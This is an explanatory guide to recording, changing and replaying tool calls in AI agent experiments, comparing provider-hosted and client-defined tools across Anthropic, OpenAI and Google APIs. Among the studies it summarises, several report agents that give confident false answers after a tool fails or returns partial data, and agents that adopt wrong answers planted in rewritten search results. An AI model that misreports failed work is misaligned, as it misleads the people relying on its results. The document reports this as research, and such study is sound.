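# Provider-hosted and client-defined tools in AI agent experiments: what researchers can record, change and replay

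## Who runs a tool call and who sees it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web search, a file store or a sandbox for running code. Researchers outside the AI companies usually reach the models through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes requests from a program over the internet and sends back the model's output. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) all offer hosted tools, which run on the provider's servers. All three also accept client-defined tools, which are functions that the researcher describes to the model and runs on their own computer.

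For someone who only wants an answer, whether a tool is hosted or self-run is mostly a matter of convenience. It matters more in an experiment, because the interesting part of a run (one complete attempt at a task, with every model output, tool call and tool result in order) usually lies between the question and the answer. A researcher might want to know which web page misled an agent, or whether the agent would have behaved differently if the page had been accurate. Researchers can see some of what happens in a hosted tool call, though how much depends on the provider, the tool and the settings, and running a tool themselves doesn't guarantee full control over it.

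A model calls a tool by generating text that requests it in a fixed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer states which operations exist and what inputs they take, the model determines when to request one, and another program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. Who runs that program varies from tool to tool.

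### A call that the researcher's program runs

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* uses a weather lookup as an example of a simple client-defined tool. The researcher first writes a definition with the name `get_weather`, a one-line description in English, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs. The only input here is the location, which is required and must be text. The researcher's program sends this definition to the API together with a question about the weather in San Francisco.

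Claude replies with a tool call instead of an answer. The response contains a block with the tool's name, the location and an identifier, and it gives `tool_use` as the reason the model stopped. The lookup happens only when the researcher's program runs it.

The program reads the location from the block, gets the weather and sends a second request containing the original question, Claude's response and a tool result with the same identifier as the call. Claude then either answers or makes another tool call, and the program repeats the process for as long as the stop reason is `tool_use`.

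The sample program returns a fixed string, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", instead of looking anything up, and a comment in the code marks where developers should put their real lookup. The example still works because the model receives only the schema and the returned result, never the code behind them. A prepared result therefore reaches the model in the same form as a real one, and much experimental method depends on this.

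The other two providers use the same loop with different names. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes it in five steps, with a `call_id` matching each output to its call. Google's *Gemini Interactions API* documents the newer of Google's two interfaces, where a function call leaves the interaction in the status `requires_action`. OpenAI and Google can also keep the earlier turns on their own servers, so the second request contains only the new result and a reference to those turns. Researchers who use this option should save every response as it arrives, because later requests no longer contain the whole run.

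A model may also request several tools at once. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a setting that limits the model to one call at a time, which makes the order of events easier to follow.

### A call that the provider runs

Suppose the researcher wants news about the Mars rover and turns on Anthropic's hosted web search. The request names the tool and its version but contains no schema or code. Claude writes a query, Anthropic's servers run the search and pass the results to the model, and the model may search several more times before it writes an answer. All of this happens inside one request, so the searches are normally over by the time a response reaches the researcher's program.

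According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, each hosted tool call appears as a block with the tool's name and input, followed in the same response by a result block with a matching identifier. Researchers can therefore log hosted calls, at least with this provider. However, their own program has no chance to record more or return something else between the call and the result.

A hosted tool call can take more than one request in two situations. First, Anthropic caps the number of rounds in its internal loop, so a long search may come back unfinished with the stop reason `pause_turn`. The researcher's program then sends the paused response back unchanged, and the model continues. Second, Claude may request a hosted tool and a client tool together, for example to fetch a web article and to run a command on the researcher's machine. Anthropic's API then postpones the fetch. The first response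 contains the request for the article without a result, the researcher's program runs the command and returns its output, and the article arrives at the start of the next response. In both situations, the researcher may see a hosted call before it has run. A logging program that looks for each result directly after its call will also misfile the article, so it needs to match calls and results by identifier.

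Google's hosted tools also follow the one-request pattern. In an example from Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API*, a user asks for the square root of Google's latest share price. Gemini searches for the price and then runs Python code to calculate the root, all in one API call. *Gemini API tooling updates* (Cocirio and Schmid, March 2026) announced that developers could combine such tools with their own functions in one request.

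Google's *Combine built-in tools and function calling*, part of the documentation for its older interface, prints the record of a run that uses both kinds of tool. The question is about today's weather in the northernmost city of the United States. The record shows a hosted search with its query, the response to that search, and then a call to the researcher's own weather function for Utqiaġvik, Alaska, where the model stops and waits for the result. The researcher has the complete weather result, having supplied it, but the visible response to the search consists of one field of search suggestions. In this interface, the hosted steps appear only if the request sets a flag.

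### Which tools fall on which side

A provider can define a tool and leave the customer to run it. Anthropic does this with its schemas for a memory store, a Bash tool (which runs typed commands), a text editor, and desktop or browser control. In these provider-schema client tools, the provider fixes the name and inputs, and the researcher's program does the work in the same loop as for the weather function. Anthropic recommends them over custom equivalents because, it says, Claude was trained on these exact schemas and so calls them more reliably and recovers better from errors, but it gives no figures for the difference. If the difference is real, the model may behave differently with two tools that do the same job because only one has the familiar schema. An experiment that swaps one for the other would then change more than where the tool runs.

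OpenAI's shell tool can run either in a hosted container, which is an isolated computer on the provider's side, or on the researcher's own system. The table below draws on that list and on those in Anthropic's *Tool reference* and Google's documentation. It also includes code interpreter, a Python tool that appears in OpenAI's request format reference, *Create a model response*.

| Provider | Hosted tools | Provider-schema client tools | Client-defined tools |
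|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Web search, web fetch, code execution, tool search, advisor (beta), MCP connector (beta) | Memory, Bash, text editor, computer use, browser use | Functions with a schema |
| OpenAI | Web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation, tool search, remote MCP, shell (hosted) | Shell (local), apply patch, computer use | Functions with a schema; custom tools with free-text input |
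| Google | Google Search, Google Maps, URL Context, File Search, Code Execution | Computer Use (preview) | Functions with a schema |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tool servers, fits the table's columns poorly. The provider's servers call the tool, but it runs on the server specified in the request, which may belong to a third party or to the researcher. The table also leaves out managed sessions, in which the provider runs the agent's whole loop.

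A tool's name is not precise enough for an experimental record. Anthropic puts a date in the identifier of most of its tools, keeps older versions available and changes how the tools behave from one version to the next. "Web search" at Anthropic can currently mean any of three versions, and one difference between them affects what the model receives.

### Instrument, perturb, replay

Instrumenting a run means setting it up so that its events are recorded. In the weather example, the researcher's program could keep a timestamped log file of each location it receives and each string it returns.

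Perturbing a run means deliberately changing one tool result or one condition and observing what the agent does differently. For example, if a user asks what to pack for San Francisco, the program could return minus 15 degrees instead of 15. The agent may then recommend a winter coat or question the figure.

Replaying a run means executing it again, from the start or from a chosen step, with stated parts held fixed. In a replay a week later, the program answers the same call with the saved string instead of looking up the weather again. Any change in the packing advice then can't come from a change in the weather, but it may still come from chance, since a model can write different things on identical input.

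With a client-defined tool, researchers can record, change and replay calls and results in the few lines of code that run between receiving the call and sending back the result. A hosted tool has no equivalent place, so being able to do one of these things doesn't mean being able to do the others. For example, a researcher may have a good record of a hosted search but no way to change what the search returns.

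### Four things a log may hold

"We logged every tool call" is ambiguous, because a log may contain the model's request, what the tool did, what the tool returned, and the input the model received, or only some of these.

The model's input to a hosted tool is usually the easiest part of the call to get. Anthropic returns the input of each hosted call, and Google shows the queries that Gemini sends to Google Search. File Search is one exception. The edition of Google's *Combine built-in tools and function calling* for the newer interface lists what a user can see of each hosted tool, and for File Search it lists "None" for both the call and the response.

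Between the call and the result, a search engine considers pages and drops some of them, and a script may alter files. Researchers mostly can't see this work when the provider hosts the tool. Google mentions that tools such as its search rely on the current time and location, so the logged query is not the whole input, and the tool may handle the same query differently next month. Researchers who run the tool themselves can observe its work, but it isn't recorded automatically. A Bash command that prints nothing may have deleted a directory, and a program that saves only the printed output will log an empty string.

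A request setting can determine whether researchers see what a hosted tool returned. OpenAI's response omits web search sources, file search passages and code interpreter output unless researchers request them. If they do, each file search result includes the file's name, a relevance score between 0 and 1 and the retrieved text. Two researchers running the same agent on the same task could therefore get very different logs if only one requested this data. Google's URL Context tool returns the addresses it visited and whether each visit succeeded, but its visible fields don't include the page text. Some hosted search results are partly encrypted.

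The model may read less than the tool returned. Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools, in the versions dated 9 February 2026 and later, use dynamic filtering, in which the model writes code to filter the results and then reads what remains. Setting `allowed_callers` to `direct` bypasses this step. The model may also see only part of the results from tools the researcher runs if it uses programmatic tool calling, because its code receives the results first.

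This last distinction affects what researchers can conclude from a log. Suppose an agent repeats a false claim, and the log of returned results includes a page containing it. If the results passed through a filter before reaching the model, the log shows only that the claim was in the results. The filter may have removed that passage, and the model may have produced the claim from its training.

In a plain client-defined call, the researcher can see nearly everything the model receives, because the model gets the same string that the program returns. Some of the surrounding text is still hidden. OpenAI converts function definitions into a syntax its models were trained on and inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the conversation. The researcher knows what the definitions contain but does not see the converted text.

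### Reasoning that neither design shows

Current models reason before they answer and between tool calls, and all three providers withhold the full text of that reasoning, even when every tool runs on the researcher's own machine. OpenAI does not return it through the API. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, said that the company showed users only summaries for safety reasons. Anthropic returns a summary, which a setting can omit, and attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Google offers optional summaries, and its *Thought signatures* describes encrypted representations of the model's thinking that accompany its function calls.

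The encrypted material passes through the researcher's own loop. OpenAI requires the program to send reasoning items back with tool outputs, and a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if it omits the signature of a function call in the current turn. So even the log of a run with only client-defined tools contains blocks that the researcher has to store and return but can't read. The amount of reasoning is easier to record than its content, because OpenAI and Google both report the number of reasoning tokens (the small units of text that models process).

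Some of this hidden text is also part of the model's input. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns, while its earlier models do not. Each response has a field that shows which mode was used. Researchers should log this field, because two runs with the same visible messages and tool results may still differ in the earlier reasoning the model received.

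## Choosing which side runs each tool

Researchers choosing between a hosted tool and their own should start with the claim they hope to publish, because a tool that suits one kind of claim can be useless for another. The claim may be about a model, an agent they have built around a model, or a product as customers get it.

### What the claim is about

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. The four-point gap is evidence about the models if both ran inside the same agent with the same tools. But if each ran inside an agent tuned for it, the gap is between two complete agents, and the models may have contributed much of it or none.

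Candidates are the things a study compares, and the candidate boundary determines which parts belong to each one. Parts inside the boundary may differ between candidates. The study must state whether each condition outside the boundary stays the same for all candidates or varies on purpose. Any other difference is a confound, a rival explanation for the result.

When a claim is about a model alone, the tools aren't part of what is being tested, so every model in the comparison needs the same ones. Hosted tools make this difficult when the models come from different companies. If Claude searches with Anthropic's tool and GPT searches with OpenAI's, the scores compare two combinations of model and search engine, whereas a client-defined search can return the same pages to both. Even the same hosted search may work differently for two Claude models, because dynamic filtering works only with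 Claude 4.6 and later models. The researcher would have to turn filtering off for both.

When a claim is about the researcher's own agent, the tools are part of what is being tested, and they can be provider-hosted or client-defined as long as the report names them. The researcher can then conclude that one agent did better than another, but not that the model was the reason. When a claim is about a provider's product, the tools are also part of what is being tested, but the provider chose them, so a researcher who replaces one is no longer testing that product.

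"Product" also needs a definition, because a developer who builds on Anthropic's API gets the hosted search as the API supplies it, while most people use these models through a chat app that adds its own instructions and settings.

Any of these results may hold only under the experiment's conditions. A researcher can test this by running the same candidate on the live web and again on a fixed corpus (a saved set of documents that replaces the web). Under Zhu and colleagues' approach, the researcher would then report the range of scores across the declared conditions. Testing on a fixed corpus alone doesn't show that a result is robust, because it covers only one condition.

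### Four questions for each tool

Once the claim is clear, the researcher can go through the agent's tools one at a time and ask:

1. Must I read the tool's full result?
2. Must I change that result?
3. Must the run be repeatable?
4. Must this be the tool that users meet?

Researchers who need to read full results usually can't use hosted web search. Anthropic's tool returns each result's address and title in readable form but encrypts the page content, according to *Web search tool*. OpenAI can list every address the model consulted, which is enough for many studies. OpenAI's file search, however, can return the retrieved text.

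Needing to change a result is a stronger reason to use a client-defined tool. Anthropic's API rejects a follow-up request if anyone has altered the encrypted content. OpenAI lets developers limit a search to certain websites or block others, which is enough if researchers only need to remove a source. But OpenAI describes no way to edit a page's text.

A researcher needs a fixed corpus if every run must search the same material, but many runs on the live web may be enough if results only need to be similar on average. OpenAI's `external_web_access: false` setting restricts its web search tool to cached and indexed pages, but the researcher doesn't control what is in that index or when it changes.

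Researchers who need to study the same tool that users encounter have to use the provider-hosted one, though even that may differ too much from the tool in a chat app to support claims about the app.

These answers can conflict. A researcher studying how a commercial search product handles a false page may need to change the search result while keeping the product's own tool. They can limit their claim to the model rather than the product, or run two experiments and report them separately. The answers can also differ between tools in one agent, which may use a hosted search tool and a calculator that the researcher runs.

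The table applies the questions to three studies.

| Study | Read in full? | Change? | Repeat exactly? | Users' own tool? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an agent believe a false search result? | Yes | Yes | Preferably | No | Client-defined search |
| Does a search product cite its sources accurately? | Only the cited pages | No | No | Yes | Hosted search, or the app itself |
| Does an agent report a failed calculation honestly? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Client-defined stub |

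### Does an agent believe a false search result?

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a search tool and 418 factual questions. The agents wrote their own queries, and the search service Tavily answered them. Before the results reached the agents, another model rewrote them so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, who used to hold the post.

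On average, the agents repeated the plausible wrong answer in 68.0% of the cases where it appeared in their tool results. The rate was still 56.4% on questions that the same model had answered correctly without a tool. For example, all 14 models correctly answered without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after a corrupted search.

The researchers needed permission to rewrite search results, so they chose Tavily, whose terms restrict storing and modifying results less than other commercial search services' terms do. They plan to release only the pages' URLs because the text may be under copyright. Other groups therefore won't be able to rerun the experiment on identical material.

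Pasting false text into the prompt can be a poor substitute for returning it through a tool. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches with six models. For search, the adoption rate was similar, at 75.4% through the tool and 77.4% when the user supplied the text. For false output from a code tool, the rate fell from 40.2% through the tool to 1.8% when the user supplied it. The two arrangements also differed in whether the model could call a tool at all, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presentation.

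*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an experiment in which no tool ran. Claude Opus 5 received a prewritten conversation containing a tool call and a result with a planted wrong code. This design is cheap and easy to repeat, but the model never decides to search or checks a second source. It therefore provides evidence about how the model reads a tool result, but little evidence about what an agent would do over a whole task.

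### Does a search product cite its sources accurately?

Here the researcher doesn't need to change anything, and a home-made search would defeat the purpose. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) asked seven systems for research reports, including GPT-5.6 and Claude models with their providers' hosted search. They collected the full text of the documents each report cited and had a model score each main conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

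In every system and dataset, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning they went materially beyond the evidence. For Gemini Deep Research, Google's report-writing agent, the share was 85% or more. The exact percentages are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or above. Still, the only search tool data the study needed was the links in the finished reports.

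The hosted tools limited what the researchers could learn about why the reports overstated their sources. They could see that GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited on one dataset. For Claude Sonnet 5, they could count only the pages it fetched in full, 2% of those it cited, because the text it received from searches was encrypted. Gemini Deep Research showed no browsing steps.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with web search turned off, giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the cited documents in the prompt along with instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. This experiment tested how the models use documents they are given, whereas the first tested them with hosted search.

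Researchers making claims about what the public sees have to collect data from the app itself. For *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health information, seven annotators recorded the sources that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview cited. The team chose these products because people use them, and separately reported a parallel audit through the companies' APIs.

### Does an agent report a failed calculation honestly?

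In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), an agent had to add up a company's revenue, but the tool that read the file returned only half the rows. The agent reported a total "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Partial results of this kind led to a confident false answer in 38.3% of runs. When the tool refused access, the agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs.

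With a hosted sandbox, a researcher would have to wait for such a failure or find a task that provokes one. A stub (a stand-in that returns a prepared result) can fail the same way every time. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) uses such repeatable failures to separate the honesty of the final report from the agent's skill at choosing tools or recovering from errors.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, used stubs for lookups, such as an account balance, in fictional company systems. Every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying couldn't help. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a dishonest answer in 14.10% of cases, either by asserting a value or by inventing a reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the stub reported an error, and 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the value.

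These rates also depend on the prompt. On the same 688 requests, the overall rate was 10.17% with a neutral prompt and 0.87% when the researchers took the prompt behind the 14.10% figure and added a requirement to state first whether the retrieval had worked. A claim about "Gemini 2.5 Flash" therefore has to specify the prompt. Sethi and colleagues also point out that stubs can't show how real tools fail. Dishonest answers may be rare in practice if real failures nearly always come with an error message, but the problem could be worse than the average suggests if many failures look like successes.

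### Convenience, control and cost

The strongest reason to use a hosted tool is that it is part of the system many researchers want to describe. It also saves a lot of engineering, because the provider maintains the search index and the page reader. The provider runs model-written code on its own machines, where a mistaken command can't delete the researcher's files. A substitute for Anthropic's search would have to reproduce its dynamic filtering.

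*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI stock predictions, gives similar reasons for using a chat product's built-in search. When the study began in April 2025, the API had no built-in search. Connecting an outside search engine would have added delay and cost, and might have biased the selection of information. The researchers also wanted their findings to apply to ordinary investors, who use the chat product. The API now has built-in search, but the argument about ordinary users still holds.

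Client-defined tools are better for comparing models and explaining behaviour, because the researcher can hold the material constant or change one piece of it. These tools can be simple. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), the search tool returned ten saved articles for each question, regardless of the agent's query, and a second tool opened them from local files. Six models received the same articles in the same order within each repetition. An agent with this tool can't find a better source by writing a better query, so the design can't be used to study search skill. Researchers would need to test separately whether any substitute behaves like live search.

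Saving money is rarely a good reason to build a client-defined search tool. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches for its hosted tool, so an experiment with 200 runs of 10 searches each would cost $20 in search fees. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed searches, and a setting caps the number of searches per turn.

The text that the searches return may cost more than the searches themselves. Anthropic counts it as input tokens, and counts it again as the model keeps searching. If each search returned 5,000 tokens, the model would read 5,000 after the first search, 10,000 after the second, and so on, up to 50,000 after the tenth. That adds up to 275,000 tokens per run and 55 million for the experiment. At $1 per million input tokens, they would cost $55 before any discount for cached text. A home-made tool that returned equally long results would create the same token bill, so replacing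 the hosted search would save only the $20 for the searches, or less if the replacement uses a paid search service.

At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, $20 pays for 24 minutes of work. A 40-hour week spent on a substitute would cost $2,000, as much as the search fees for 20,000 such runs. The work can also involve much more than connecting a search service. Yang and colleagues had to choose false answers for 418 questions under three conditions, set up one model to rewrite results and another to judge answers, and compare 200 of the judgments with human labels. They used AI tools for some of the coding but still had to review the output. This labour is worth paying for when a study has to change what the agent reads, but it would add very little to a study that only counts citations.

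### Testing one tool and reporting on another

A common error is to test a model with a tool the researchers built themselves and then report the results as findings about the product. This is an easy mistake because the model and the product often have similar names and the API is convenient to work with. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that APIs make large experiments cheaper and keep out noise from the chat interface, but that people who use chatbots don't encounter the API.

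Even when researchers use the provider's own search, an API can draw on very different sources from the provider's app. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini apps. They sent each question to the matching API, with hosted search available, less than a second after the app had answered. On average, the ChatGPT app and OpenAI's API shared only 12.0% of their combined source websites, and the Gemini app and its API shared 14.8%.

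Some of the difference between app and API is ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated a question in the same app, the two answers shared only 26.0% of their websites for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. The overlap between app and API was about half that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The logged-out ChatGPT app didn't show which model it was using, so the app and API may have used different models.

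Results from the API and the chatbot apps also differ without search. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven systems on nine benchmarks. They switched off the tools in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to search. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions barely changed the gap. A researcher who uses the API and also replaces the search tool adds another difference between the experiment and the app.

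A reader can usually catch the error by comparing the subject of the main claim with the methods section. If the title or abstract names ChatGPT, the methods should describe runs in ChatGPT. An API model identifier, an outside search service, saved pages or stubs are warning signs if there are no runs on the product itself. The report should also say which parts of the agent were held fixed and give the tool versions, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, the reader can't tell what the score describes.

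Another check is to replace the product's name with a description of what the researchers ran. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 mini, using a Tavily search whose results the researchers had rewritten, gave the planted answer in 72.0% of the cases where that answer appeared. A careless summary might say that ChatGPT repeats 72% of the false claims it finds online, although the researchers limit their own claims to models and agents.

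## Recording hosted web and file search

A researcher who uses hosted search has to build the log from what the provider returns. Queries and URLs are fairly easy to get. The text of the pages is much harder to get, but researchers often need it to explain why an agent reached a conclusion.

### Anthropic's web search and web fetch

Anthropic illustrates its web search with a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The response contains the query, "claude shannon birth date", followed by the results. Each result has an address, a title, a page age (the date of the site's last update) and the encrypted page content. Claude's answer comes next. Every citation in it repeats the source's address and title and adds `cited_text`, an excerpt of up to 150 characters.

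Those excerpts are the only page text the researcher can read. In the example, the request used 6,039 input tokens, but the only readable source text is part of one Wikipedia sentence, cut off mid-word. If Claude reads a page without citing it, the log records the page's address, title and age but none of its text. This is a serious gap for research on misleading pages, because an agent may pick up a false claim from one page and cite another.

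Researchers should save the encrypted content and send it back unchanged in later requests, because the API decrypts it to restore the search results to Claude's context.

The API returns status code 200, which normally means success, even when a search fails, and puts an error object where the list of results would be. A search that works but finds nothing returns an empty list. If the logging program checks only the status code, a researcher may later mistake a rate-limited search for one that found nothing.

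The web fetch tool, which opens a page at a given address, leaves a much fuller record. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the result contains the address, the title, the page's full text and a `retrieved_at` timestamp. For a PDF, the response contains the file itself in encoded form. The tool extracts the PDF's text automatically, and a researcher who extracts it with other software may get slightly different text, especially from tables. Citations are optional for web fetch. If the researcher turns them on, each gives the start and end positions of the cited passage in the document.

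Claude chooses which pages to fetch and, as Singha Roy and colleagues found, may fetch very few of the pages it cites, so adding web fetch to an agent doesn't make its searches readable. A researcher could tell the model to fetch every page before citing it, but that would change the agent's behaviour as well as the log.

The fetched text can also differ from the page a person would see in a browser. The tool doesn't support pages that build their content with JavaScript, and it cuts off long documents if the researcher sets a limit. It keeps cached copies, so Claude may receive an older version of a page, and `retrieved_at` doesn't show when the publisher last changed the page. Anthropic's *web fetch tool* has a `use_cache` setting for bypassing the cache, starting with the version dated 9 March 2026.

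### OpenAI's web search

OpenAI reports a search as a series of actions the model took. A `search` action usually includes the queries. An `open_page` action gives the address of the page the model opened, and a `find_in_page` action gives the page's address and the text the model looked for. Only reasoning models can open pages or search within them.

A researcher can also request `web_search_call.action.sources`, the complete list of URLs the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. Some entries are live feeds with labels such as `oai-sports`, `oai-weather` and `oai-finance`. The researcher can log that the model used the weather feed, for example, but has no web page to archive.

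OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe any way to get the text of an ordinary web page from a search. Its request format reference lists four fields for a web search call: identifier, action, status and type. Researchers can also request `web_search_call.results`, but OpenAI's search guide describes it only for image results. The option takes one line to add, so it's worth testing what it returns in a pilot run with the chosen model.

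OpenAI's citations also contain less evidence than Anthropic's. They give the source's URL and title and mark where the citation appears in the model's answer, but they don't quote the source, so researchers have to open the page to check whether it supports what the model wrote there.

Two further settings affect how much the model can read. `search_context_size` can be low, medium or high, but these levels don't correspond to exact token counts. `return_token_budget` can remove the standard cap on how much text a long search returns. Both settings belong in the log because two runs with the same list of addresses may have given the model different amounts of text, though neither setting lets the researcher see that text.

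### File search and Google's tools

Recording is much easier when the agent searches the researcher's own files. OpenAI's file search lists its queries, and it also returns the retrieved passages if the request includes `file_search_call.results`. The researcher already has the complete files, so they can find each passage in context.

A file's name doesn't identify its version, however. OpenAI lets researchers attach up to 16 labels to each file and returns them with the results, so a label with a version number or date would show which edition of a document the model received. Researchers should also specify the ranker, the component that orders the results. The options are `auto` and a version dated 15 November 2024, and only the dated one protects against an unannounced change.

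Google's tools record less. They record queries or addresses but no page text, and the newer interface records nothing for File Search.

The table compares the Anthropic and OpenAI tools.

| Hosted tool | What the model asked for | Sources | Readable source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic web search | Query | Address, title, page age | Cited excerpts of up to 150 characters |
| Anthropic web fetch | Address | Address, title, retrieval time | Full text, or the PDF file |
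| OpenAI web search | Actions, usually with queries | Every address, if requested | None documented for web pages |
| OpenAI file search | Queries | File name, identifier and score, if requested | Retrieved passages, if requested |

### When code reads the results first

Dynamic filtering, the default in Anthropic's newer search and fetch tools, adds a step between the result and the model.

Suppose a user asks whether Apple or Google shares have the better price-to-earnings ratio, an example from Anthropic's documentation. Claude writes a short program that runs the searches. Anthropic's servers run the program in a container and pass it the search results. The program might print only the lines that mention a share price or earnings. Claude then reads the printed lines and either answers or writes another program.

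The response still contains the search results, but they now record what the program received. Each nested search has a `caller` field that identifies the code execution call that made it, and the response also includes that call's result. To reconstruct what happened, the researcher needs to link all of these blocks by their identifiers. The page content the program works on arrives encrypted, so a pilot run should establish how much of the program's output is readable.

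In the version dated 18 March 2026, the `response_inclusion` setting can remove most of this record. Its default value, `full`, keeps the nested searches in the response. The value `excluded` removes both the calls and the results once the code has finished, so the researcher loses the queries and addresses too. Excluding them doesn't reduce token use, because Claude reads the program's output either way.

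Researchers can turn filtering off by setting `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]` or by using the basic versions that Anthropic still offers, `web_search_20250305` for search and `web_fetch_20250910` for fetch. Claude then receives the results directly, without a model-written program first removing part of them. The content of search results is still encrypted.

Turning filtering off may make the agent worse at its task. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests of two models on BrowseComp and DeepsearchQA, with and without filtering. The models had no other tools. Each BrowseComp question has a single answer that is deliberately hard to find online. DeepsearchQA questions require a complete set of answers, and the F1 score penalises both wrong answers and missing ones.

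| Benchmark and model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp accuracy, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| BrowseComp accuracy, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA F1, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA F1, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Anthropic summarises this as an average improvement of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens. The four gains in the table average 11 percentage points, so the improvement relative to the starting scores is larger, about 25% on average. After weighting tokens by price, Anthropic found that filtering lowered costs for Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks but raised them for Opus 4.6, because the model also has to write the filtering code.

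These are the company's own measurements on models from February 2026, and the effect on newer models may be different. But an agent with filtering turned off may find noticeably less than the default one customers get. That may be acceptable for the sake of a simpler record in a study of how a model handles the pages it reads, but probably not in a study of how well Claude searches. To cover both cases, a researcher could run a sample of tasks with and without filtering and report how much the scores differ.

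### A recording procedure

The following procedure covers the main gaps. Researchers have to set up most of it before the first run, because they can't request a field after a response has left it out.

1. **Pin the versions.** Use dated identifiers for the tools, such as `web_search_20260318` at Anthropic or `web_search_2025_08_26` at OpenAI. Save the exact model identifier and all tool settings with each run, including the location, any domain filters and the amount of search context.

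2. **Request the optional data.** At OpenAI, ask for web search sources and file search results. At Anthropic, leave `response_inclusion` at `full`, turn on citations for web fetch, and decide whether to allow dynamic filtering. In Google's older interface, set the flag that makes hosted steps visible.

3. **Save the raw response first.** Write the complete response to disk before any other program parses it. A parser that keeps only the fields it recognises will discard encrypted blocks and any fields the provider adds later.

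4. **Record the time of each event.** Anthropic's search results have no retrieval time. With streaming, which sends a response piece by piece, the query and the results arrive as separate events, and the program can timestamp both. Without streaming, it knows only when the whole response arrived.

5. **Archive the pages at once.** As soon as an address appears, have a separate program download the page. Save the content, the time, the status code and the final address after any redirects. Also store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that will reveal any later change. Include pages that the model consulted but didn't cite.

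6. **Compare the excerpts.** Check whether each passage that Anthropic quotes appears in the archived copy, and mark the pages where it doesn't.

Batch processing makes the fifth step harder. Anthropic accepts searches in batches but limits how fast it runs them, so large batches can take longer. The researcher may therefore receive the addresses well after the model has read the pages. Ordinary requests are better when the pages are likely to change.

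Storage is rarely a problem. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 10 kilobytes, so 200 runs that each consulted 50 such pages would produce roughly 100 megabytes of text. Images and PDFs would add more. Copyright may prevent researchers from publishing the archive, but they can still use a private copy to check their conclusions.

### Why a later copy is not proof

Even a copy made seconds after the search shows only what the site sent to the researcher's computer. The site may send different content to visitors from another country or to a program it identifies as a bot. The provider may have used an older copy from its cache, and the model may have received only part of the page. If the researcher makes the copy months later, the publisher may also have edited or removed the text.

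An archived page is better evidence of what Claude read when it contains an excerpt that Claude quoted. If Claude quoted 150 characters and the same text appears in the researcher's copy, that passage was probably in both versions of the page, but the match doesn't establish that Claude read the next paragraph.

Searching again with a date filter doesn't solve the problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied date-filtered search for retrospective forecasting, in which a model must predict a past event using only information from before it happened. They concluded that such searches aren't reliable enough for credible evaluation and recommended stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

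*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026), which ran its own web tools, gives an idea of how much a good log can preserve. It gave 16 models the same 100 search tasks and kept one run per model and task, 1,600 in total. The models had five simple tools, one each for finding a page, opening it, reading part of it, searching its text and listing its links. The search tool returned only titles and addresses, so the models had to request any page text explicitly.

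In one of the runs, Qwen3.7-Plus was looking for a conference venue in central London and opened the website of BMA House. The log records that the page had 10,376 characters and that the model read the first 3,000. The model then searched the page for "delegate" and received four matches with the surrounding text. A researcher with only the address and an archived copy of the page wouldn't know which parts the model had read.

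Across all the runs, Liu and colleagues recorded 24,482 searches, 21,351 page openings and about 44.6 million characters of text that the models read. They kept the text in the order each model received it, along with the final answers. The release doesn't include the large caches of complete pages, so other researchers can reanalyse what the models read but can't recover the rest of each page from it.

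The run records also lack some settings. Each record includes the limit of 120 steps, but the researchers had to take other values from an archived configuration. Saving all the settings with each run, as in the first step of the procedure, would have avoided this.

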